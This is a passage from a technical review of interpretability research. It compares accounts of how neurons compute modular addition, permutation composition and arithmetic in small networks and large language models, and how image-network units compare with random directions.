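The dispute is partly about facts. The claim that learned attention gives the neurons a circle of angle sums looks wrong for the networks tested, including the original Clock model. But the claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same is too strong, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention a few first-layer neurons also carry a second-degree term, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. The strong difference in gradient symmetricity is compatible with their discs, because gradients depend on how the network would respond if an embedding moved slightly, whereas the discs describe only the points that real inputs produce.

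Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical means of carrying it out. They place their scheme at the level of the problem, so two different procedures could both satisfy it. Zhong and colleagues described the procedure, and at that level it matters whether attention multiplies or the neurons take absolute values.

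Later papers use both descriptions. Nguyen credits the approximate Chinese remainder scheme with unifying all known addition algorithms, while Sager and colleagues still treat the Pizza algorithm as an alternative to rule out. The broader description is enough to predict how the number of frequencies grows with p. To predict which input pairs will be hardest for a network, we need the narrower description, including how the two input phases are related across each frequency group.

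## Neurons trained on permutations and other groups

Modular addition composes the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of a few objects also form a group, though the order of composition matters. Two research teams trained the same kind of network to compose permutations and came to different conclusions about what its neurons represent.

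### Matrices in place of waves

Write 231 for the permutation that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The product ab means applying b first and then a. The six permutations of three objects correspond to the six motions that map an equilateral triangle with numbered corners onto itself:

| Permutation | Motion of the triangle | Sign | Trace of the 2 × 2 matrix | Corner 3 moves to |
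|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 231 | Rotation by 120° | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 312 | Rotation by 240° | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 213 | Reflection | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 321 | Reflection | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 132 | Reflection | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A representation of a group assigns a matrix R(a) to each element a so that R(ab) = R(a)R(b). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation assigns each permutation the 2 × 2 matrix that rearranges the corners of an equilateral triangle, centered at the origin, in the same way.

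The matrices of these representations have 1, 1 and 4 entries, for a total of six, the size of the group. Each entry gives a list of six numbers, one per permutation. Any list of six input weights is a unique weighted sum of these lists, just as any list of p weights is a sum of waves. In modular addition, the matrix for frequency k is a rotation by the angle 2πka/p, and its entries are the cosine and sine of that angle, up to sign. A neuron whose weights use only one irreducible representation is therefore the counterpart of a single-frequency neuron.

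The trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) can identify the right answer. If c = ab, then R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹ is the identity matrix. In the standard representation its trace is 2, while any wrong answer gives 0 or −1. For modular addition, the same calculation gives 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is twice the Clock's logit.

### The claim that networks multiply matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks carry out this calculation by using the input weights to look up R(a) and R(b), the ReLU neurons to multiply the matrices, and the output weights to compute the trace for each candidate answer. Their main network had 128 hidden neurons and composed permutations of five objects, of which there are 120.

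The logits fitted the proposal well. The traces of the sign and four-dimensional standard representations together explained 84.8% of their variance. These representations also accounted for almost all of the input weights. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and two were never active.

As in the transformer that adds modulo 113, the product term that mattered for the output was a small part of each neuron's activation. In the standard neurons, terms in R(a) and R(b) alone explained about 77% of the variance, and terms in R(ab) explained only 11.3%. Yet removing the R(ab) terms raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing, while removing the R(a) and R(b) terms made no difference.

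Chughtai and colleagues found similar results for seven groups, in both simple networks and transformers, although the networks used different representations in different training runs. There is strong evidence that the networks depend on these representations, but weaker evidence about the multiplication step, because measuring R(ab) in the activations does not explain how the ReLU neurons produce it.

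### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion after plotting the inputs to individual neurons. One neuron's weights took only a few distinct values, and permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 123 and 213 form a subgroup because both leave corner 3 in place, and so does any product of them. Composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. If the fixed element is applied last, the cosets of this subgroup are the pairs that send corner 3 to the same corner: {123, 213}, {231, 321} and {312, 132}. If it is applied first, they are the pairs that send the same corner to corner 3. The only subgroups of addition modulo a prime are the identity alone and the whole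 group, so only approximate cosets are available there.

A neuron can use cosets to test whether the product ab sends 1 to 2. In this example, the places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron's weight for a is the value of the place that a sends to 2, and its weight for b is minus the value of the place where b sends 1. If these places are the same, ab sends 1 to 2 and the weights cancel. Otherwise their sum is nonzero.

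ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so an active neuron means that ab does not send 1 to 2, but an inactive one could mean either. A second neuron with opposite input weights is active when the first neuron's sum is negative. The output weights of both neurons favour answers that do not send 1 to 2. Nine such tests identify a permutation of three objects, and 25 identify a permutation of five.

To see how common such neurons were, Stander and colleagues scored each neuron by adding up the variance of its weights within each coset and dividing by the total variance. A score of 0 means the weights are constant on every coset. For a subgroup with five cosets, a score below 1 means the cosets explain over 80% of the variance. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup, and most of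 those scored below one millionth. Removing every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

Stander and colleagues argued that cosets also explain the earlier evidence. Suppose a network counts how many objects ab and c send to the same place. For three objects, the count is 3 for the right answer and 1 or 0 for wrong ones. The count is always one more than the trace of the standard representation, and the same is true for five objects. A network that counts shared cosets can therefore produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence of matrix multiplication.

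The output weights provided more direct support. Neurons tuned to the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was close to zero for neurons that shared only a family of equivalent subgroups, which often have the same representation.

### Causal tests and a control

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account by altering the trained networks, and all of its predictions held. Under this account, swapping the weights for a and b should ruin performance, because the two inputs use different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of one input's weights should also ruin it, but reversing the sign of both inputs' weights should not, because the weights would still cancel. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help, since each neuron would then detect every mismatch. Noise that pushes the neurons' values up should do more harm than noise that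 pushes them down, because many sums are meant to be zero.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the tests on addition modulo 53, where no network can use exact cosets. The table shows mean accuracy over 128 training runs for each task:

| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
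| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both columns. Using an absolute value also improved the modular networks, lowering their loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues considered this kind of improvement especially hard to explain without cosets, but the cancellation of ReLU's ½x part, as in the p = 23 network, explains it in both cases. The coset account could have failed these tests, but passing them does little to favour it over the alternatives.

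### Combining the two descriptions

Wu and colleagues argue that both teams described the neurons correctly but incompletely. Cosets alone do not explain why each neuron has a single representation. For instance, the membership pattern of one 12-element subgroup of the five-object permutations is 55.6% standard and 44.4% another representation. Stander and colleagues observed, but could not explain, that the neurons nevertheless end up with one representation. Conversely, weights can belong entirely to one representation without being constant on cosets, as in the trace column for three objects, which has values 2, −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0.

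The combined description uses a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange (a ρ-set, in their terms). For three objects, these can be the corners of the triangle. For five, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Apart from overall scale, a neuron's weights are

weight for a: v · R(a)u
weight for b: u · R(b)t
weight for answer c: v · R(c)t

where v is one of the corners, t is the negative of a corner, and u is a direction that all neurons in the group share. The coset neuron described above has this form. Its values 1, 0 and −1 are, up to scale, the positions of the triangle's corners along u. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has this kind of structure exactly when it has one representation and is also constant on cosets.

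A complete group of neurons must cover every pair of corners. The smallest suitable set of corners has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for its product with the sign, which is also four-dimensional, so the two representations need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned the standard representation much more often.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running the network on every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Proofs based on the combined description guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Proofs based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network. This is not strong evidence against the coset account, because an inefficient proof can also produce a poor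 bound.

In many of the networks without a useful bound, the neurons did not all share the same direction u, or some pairs of corners were missing. Still, the description of individual neurons as having a single representation and constant weights on cosets held in every network Wu and colleagues examined. The explanation of how the neurons work together was verified for only about half of the networks.

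McCracken and colleagues use the coset results to argue for a common account of modular addition and permutations, with approximate cosets as the link.

### What a squaring neuron converges to

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irreducible representation. If the representation has complex entries, the neuron also keeps its conjugate, much as a real wave combines two complex ones.

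The theorem also specifies the neuron's weights within that representation. In a representation of dimension d, each of the neuron's three lists of weights can have up to d² independent coefficients, which form a matrix. Training reduces each matrix to rank one, so two vectors are enough to describe it. For real representations, the weights then have the same form as the formulas above, but u, v and t can be any vectors. For modular addition, the relation between the three lists reduces to the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

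This form explains how a group of neurons can multiply matrices when no single neuron does. Squaring a neuron's total input produces the product

(v · R(a)u)(u · R(b)t)

If many neurons share v and t and their directions u are evenly spread, the average of this product is proportional to v · R(ab)t, which matches the output weight for the right answer.

The proof treats training as increasing an energy that measures how well the three coefficient matrices agree. Mixtures of representations and matrices of higher rank can be equilibria, but they are unstable, and training from a random start almost never ends at one. The result requires neurons that square their input, training on the full composition table, and weight vectors of fixed length, so Memana's ReLU counterexample is consistent with it. The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation that is valid while the logits are small.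 He et al. show that the approximate and exact training paths stay close over any fixed period if the output scale is small enough, but the convergence result concerns only the approximate loss.

In a second stage of training, the directions stay fixed and only the output scale grows. This drives the loss to zero if the network already ranks the right answer first. He and colleagues prove that the network meets this condition for commutative groups in which no nontrivial representation is its own conjugate, and they rely on experiments for other groups.

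One experiment used a group of 21 elements with representations of dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. The network reached perfect accuracy, and the 20 neurons shown each had one representation and its conjugate. The coefficient matrices approached rank one and the predicted alignment. In another experiment, on permutations of four objects, neurons ended up with higher-dimensional representations more often, even though lower-dimensional ones can reach a higher energy. This is probably because of the random start, which gives a three-dimensional representation nine of a weight list's 24 coordinates and the sign representation only one.

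### Where the descriptions separate

The theorem supports the representation description but not the coset one. For three objects, v · R(a)u is constant on the cosets of a two-element subgroup only if u or v lies on one of the triangle's mirror lines. Rotating these vectors consistently in all three weight lists leaves the energy unchanged, and the random starting weights favour no direction. A squaring neuron in the standard representation should therefore almost always end up with six different weights. It would fit one representation perfectly but fail the coset test, so the coset pattern in ReLU networks must come from something the theorem leaves out, possibly ReLU itself.

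Whether the neuron axes are special also depends on whether neurons are described by representations or by cosets. Adding the input weights of two standard neurons gives another list in the standard representation, so by that measure the neurons are no better than other directions within their group of neurons, as with neurons of the same frequency. But if one neuron's weights depend on which place a sends to 1 and the other's on which place a sends to 2, their sum generally takes six different values and isn't constant on any cosets, so by the coset measure the individual neurons are better units than their mixtures.

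A near-perfect fit to a neuron's weights cannot settle which description is right, because the same weights can fit both. Three other tests were more informative because they separated the two descriptions: comparing output weights within and across cosets, repeating the interventions on a group without usable subgroups, and trying to derive the network's accuracy from each description.

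## Arithmetic neurons in large language models

The networks in the earlier cases learned only one small task, whereas a large language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text. Researchers have found waves in these models too, even though ordinary sums do not wrap around as sums on a clock do, so waves are not obviously needed. They disagree about the neurons involved. Some describe a Fourier method like the one in the small networks, and others describe a large collection of rules of thumb.

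Ordinary addition has no modulus, so the simplest way to describe a wave is by its period, the number of steps it takes to repeat. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it can track the last digit of a number.

### Waves in the logits

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer language model GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. They converted the output of each attention and MLP block into logits for the candidate answers, then took the Fourier transform of these logits across the answers. The strongest short-period components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, one MLP block raised the logits of all even numbers, while long-period components raised the logits of all answers near 108.

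They tested both kinds of wave by filtering them out of the blocks' outputs. Short waves here have a period of about 10 or less.

| Blocks filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors were as expected. Without the low-frequency components in the MLP blocks, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the high-frequency components in attention, it was off by less than 6.

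The waves come from pre-training on text. A GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, from random weights, had none of these short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. In pre-trained models, the number embeddings already contain them. Zhou and colleagues also found similar periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with a few worked examples and did not train further. These results concern the output of whole blocks, which could be periodic even if no single neuron were.

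### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), none of them specially trained on arithmetic. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on a different problem. They considered a component important if the replacement greatly changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers.

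In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. For each of the four operators, about 200 neurons per layer in those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's behaviour when the rest were fixed at their average activations. This makes 3,200 neurons per operator over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of an operator's important neurons were unique to it.

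Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and saw several kinds of pattern, which they call heuristics:

- A range neuron fires when a number or the result lies in some interval. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- A modulo neuron fires for a particular remainder, for instance when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5.
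- A pattern neuron fires for particular digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- Less common kinds fire when the two numbers are equal or, in division, for a small set of unrelated results.

To classify a neuron, they compared the prompts that fit a rule with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as an instance of the rule. For rules about the result, they also considered how much the neuron's output weights raised the right answer's score. By this method, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

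The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operator. They suggest that these neurons may also follow heuristics that are hard for people to describe. That is possible, but it would make the theory difficult to refute. The 91% figure also depends on a generous list of rules, with 83 possible remainder rules for each operand and for the result, and on a threshold that the researchers chose by inspecting the errors.

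The ablations are stronger evidence. Setting all the neurons of one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. In a second experiment, neurons were selected separately for each prompt. Removing those whose rules fit the problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. Each neuron therefore adds a little to the right answer's logit, and the answer depends on many of them.

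Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a single algorithm, and that the Fourier findings describe only part of the mechanism.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix.

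They fitted the helix to the residual stream at the position of the first number. To test whether GPT-J used it, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number and inserted the fitted values for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much harm as removing the whole activation.

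A helix for a + b fitted well at the final position. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the separate helices for a and b into this one with the Clock method, which the transformer that adds modulo 113 also uses. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build the new helix, and most of those from layer 19 onwards turn it into logits.

For the neurons, they first used gradients to estimate which ones mattered. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to solve 80% of the prompts with the others fixed at their averages. They modelled each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum before the nonlinearity, as

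N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)]

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. This gives 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to describe 10,000 pairs. Replacing the real preactivations of all the selected neurons with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

This is good evidence that the neurons read from the helix, but it does not show that they are single-frequency neurons, because the formula lets each neuron mix four periods and three quantities. The formula should also fit to some extent anyway, because a preactivation is a weighted sum of the residual stream, which the helix already describes well.

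Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. The a + b helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suspect this is because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

The closest match to the small networks comes from the same Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) studied how it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had found that language models place months and weekdays on circles, so one might expect modular addition with period 12 for months and 7 for weekdays.

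Instead, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activity from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model output 14. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, the copied activity produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

Most of the combining happens in the MLP of layer 18. Before this MLP, one can swap the starting month or the number of months between two prompts and get the predicted answer. After it, swapping the starting month mostly fails, but swapping the answer works. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output-weight vector lies in the small subspace that carries the answer. If d is that vector and R projects onto the subspace, the score is

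ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4. Of these, 16 also passed this threshold for months and 15 for weekdays, and the list for hours included only one neuron outside the 28. The researchers picked the threshold by eye, but it is well above the score of about 0.06 that a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would get for a 16-dimensional subspace. A neuron that scores 0.4 may still affect much else, because only 16% of the squared length of its output weights lies in the subspace.

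The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 12, 7 or 24. Averaged over all problems with the same sum, each neuron's activation rises and falls with its group's period as the sum increases. Its output weights also point towards directions that represent a sine and cosine of the sum at that period. As in the small networks, a neuron's response and its effect have the same frequency.

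Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons as a group by setting all neurons in layer 18 except the 28 to zero, setting only the 28 to zero, or reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations. The calendar and clock results below are for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
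| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing these 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by 70 points, while removing the other 99.8% of the layer lowers it by 8. Most of the 8-point loss comes from sums of two large numbers, so the list probably misses some neurons with long periods. The tests left all other layers intact, so the 28 neurons are enough for this layer's part of addition, but not for addition as a whole. Accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero is still well above chance, so the model has other ways to get some of the answers.

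Reversing the neurons' signs lowers accuracy more than removing the neurons does. The low accuracies alone do not establish that the neurons carry waves, because reversing any component that supports the right answer would lower accuracy. But the result is expected if they do, since a reversed wave peaks half a period away. The period-10 group would then favour answers that are off by 5, and the period-2 group would favour answers of the wrong parity.

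A more specific test used only the two neurons with period 2. One fires when exactly one of the two numbers is even, and the second fires when both are. Setting both neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as their tuning predicts.

### How the 28 neurons add

Llama's MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u. For an input vector h, its activation is

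SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A gated neuron can therefore multiply two quantities directly. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on the hours task, one set of weights reads mainly the starting time and the other mainly the number of hours to add. One neuron with period 5, for example, has a gate that responds to starting times that are multiples of five, while its other weights respond to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on.

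The Clock method needs products of this kind, so Llama might use gating to carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. On plain addition prompts, however, both sets of weights in each of the 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

Each neuron contributes a vector along a fixed direction in its group's plane, scaled by an amount that depends on the problem. No neuron computes the sum by itself, but the group's vectors add up to one whose angle gives the sum's position within the group's period. When the problem is to find the time four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all produce angles that match 22, while those with periods 50 and 100 produce almost no output.

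Feucht and colleagues also tried to control the answer by setting the waves in the residual stream directly. On average, the model's answer moved to the target, but only when they made the waves ten times their normal size, and on some prompts the method mostly failed. The waves at this layer evidently do not determine the answer alone. The study covers only one model and does not explain how that model turns 14 into February.

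### Symbols, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic, they should also be active when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* on three Llama models, writing each problem as an arithmetic expression, a word problem and a line of Python. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept the top 200 per layer in the second half of Llama-3-8B. For addition, 784 neurons were on all three lists, about a quarter of each list.

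Fixing the shared neurons at their average activations quickly degraded performance, while fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

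They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The transfer supports only part of this conclusion. The successful run had already solved the same problem, so its late activations contain the answer, and copying them shows that the model encodes answers in the same neurons across formats. But the failed run may have gone wrong earlier, for instance because attention heads delivered the wrong numbers.

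Under the classification method of Nikankin and colleagues, 594 of the 784 addition neurons matched some heuristic. Of these, 53.9% belonged to exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% if the labels were shuffled. The exact-match rate averaged only 30.6% over the four operators. An exact match is a strict test because many neurons have several labels, and for addition the labels in any two formats overlapped by 83% on average. Most shared neurons therefore keep part of their role, but the abstract's claim that they "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" is too strong.

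### Heuristics as pieces of digit circuits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed that heuristic neurons belong to larger circuits, each responsible for one digit of the answer. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguished the additions at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another problem. If the units neurons are given their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer to 347 + 231 should change from 578 to 573.

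In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units neurons changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of additions. The rate was 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. In the 70B model, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. When the other problem involved a carry, replacing the units neurons mostly changed the units digit without adding 1 to the tens.

In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied belonged to one of these circuits, so the interventions reveal little about any particular neuron. The link to heuristics, which Baeumel and colleagues present as preliminary, is based on a small visual check of the 20 highest-scoring neurons per digit and layer. For example, a neuron that responded to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit.

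### Telling waves from rules

The Fourier and heuristic descriptions overlap because a remainder detector is itself periodic. A neuron that fires only for numbers ending in 4 repeats every ten steps, and one can write it as a sum of waves. The difference is in how many waves it needs. The table gives the top share, leaving out the constant, for three ideal detectors that output 1 when their rule applies and 0 otherwise:

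| Rule | Periods of its waves | Top share |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 1.00 |
| Remainder 4 on division by 5 | 5 and 2.5, equally | 0.50 |
| Ends in 4 | 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, equally, and 2 at half that energy | 0.22 |

The two descriptions are the same for parity, so finding neurons with period 2 in Llama does not show which one is correct. There is still some evidence for a rule, because the even neuron responds to two even numbers but not to two odd ones, although both pairs have an even sum.

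For longer periods, the published classifications cannot show whether a neuron is sinusoidal or a detector, because they use only the prompts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly cos(2π(a − 4)/10). Its strongest prompts are those in which a ends in 4, so it would get a perfect score as a detector for that digit. But when a ends in 3 or 5, it has 81% of its peak activation, while a true detector would have none. Measuring the top share over all prompts, for the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled, would distinguish sinusoidal neurons from detectors.

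The evidence from whole layers somewhat favors smooth waves. A detector for the last digit needs the wave with period 3.33 as much as the one with period 10, but Zhou and colleagues do not list 3.33 among the strong periods. This is only indirect evidence about neurons, and it comes from a different model.

Range neurons are easier to test. On numbers from 0 to 99, a wave with period 100 has a single peak and can look like a range detector, but on numbers up to 199 it has a second peak 100 steps later. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar in the outputs. When they copied the activity for a sum of 14 into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 often rose as well, which would not happen with a detector for the range around 14.

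Interventions could distinguish the accounts more directly. If the neurons with period 10 form one Fourier group, rotating their combined arrow by a tenth of a circle should make the group promote an answer one higher, whatever the problem. There is no reason to expect this if the neurons follow independent rules. In an ablation test, removing a detector should harm performance only on prompts where it fires, whereas removing a wave should also harm performance on prompts where it is strongly negative. Nikankin and colleagues compared prompts that fit a rule with all other prompts, which does not separate those near the peak from those half a period away.

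A purely Fourier account with the published periods, which all divide 100, has difficulty explaining remainders that do not fit base 10. Nikankin and colleagues classified one neuron in layer 29 of Llama3-8B as responding to subtractions whose results are divisible by 8. If such neurons are common and important, the groups in layer 18 are only part of the mechanism.

The two accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. The 28 neurons are all in layer 18, where the model computes the sum, while most of the 3,200 heuristic neurons are in later layers, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J turns the sum into an answer. Late neurons can be very specific. For example, one in the last layer of Llama3-8B has output weights that favour the ten numbers from 250 to 259 above all others, and "results in the 250s" describes it much more briefly than any sum of waves could.

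## Image-recognition neurons compared with random directions

A short description of a neuron, such as "results in the 250s", is evidence that the neuron is special only if a random direction in the same layer would not fit an equally short description. Researchers first made this comparison in image-recognition networks, and the result depended on how they measured interpretability.

### The most active images

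A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random directions, each a randomly weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual neurons.

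Szegedy and colleagues compared the images by eye, without a score. Looking only at the top images is also a weak test, because if a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. A direction may still respond inconsistently to the thousands of images that activate it less, and they acknowledged that their method does not explain those responses.

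### Scoring units against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual check with a score computed over a whole dataset. They merged several image collections into a single dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark which pixels show the concept.

The networks were convolutional, which means that each neuron (or "unit") applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a coarse map of activations. The scoring has four steps:

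1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the total area that the two regions cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Count the unit as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

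A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 1% of the image area and the unit's marked region covers 0.5%, the unit passes when about 12% of its region lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In their study, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

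### Rotating the layer

To compare units with random directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of the 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. If f(x) is the list of activations and Q a random rotation, each entry of Qf(x) is the activation along one random direction. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and give the same outputs. The number of concept detectors fell by 80% after the rotation. It would have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction.

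They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α. At α = 0 the axes are the original units, and at α = 1 they are the random directions. The number of detectors decreased as the rotation grew.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more. The researchers then froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones, so the upper layers could learn almost equally well from either.

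The rotation experiment also helps explain the earlier result from Szegedy and colleagues. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's. Szegedy and colleagues probably described the top images correctly but were wrong to generalise from them.

The rotation result shows that the unit axes are better than random directions, but not that they are the best available. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so it blends the whole layer. A well-chosen combination of a few units could do better than any single unit. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which linear combinations captured coherent features better on average than individual units did.

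The number of detectors also depends on how the network is trained and how wide its layers are. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Tripling the width of conv5 to 768 units produced more detectors at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

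### Whether selective units matter

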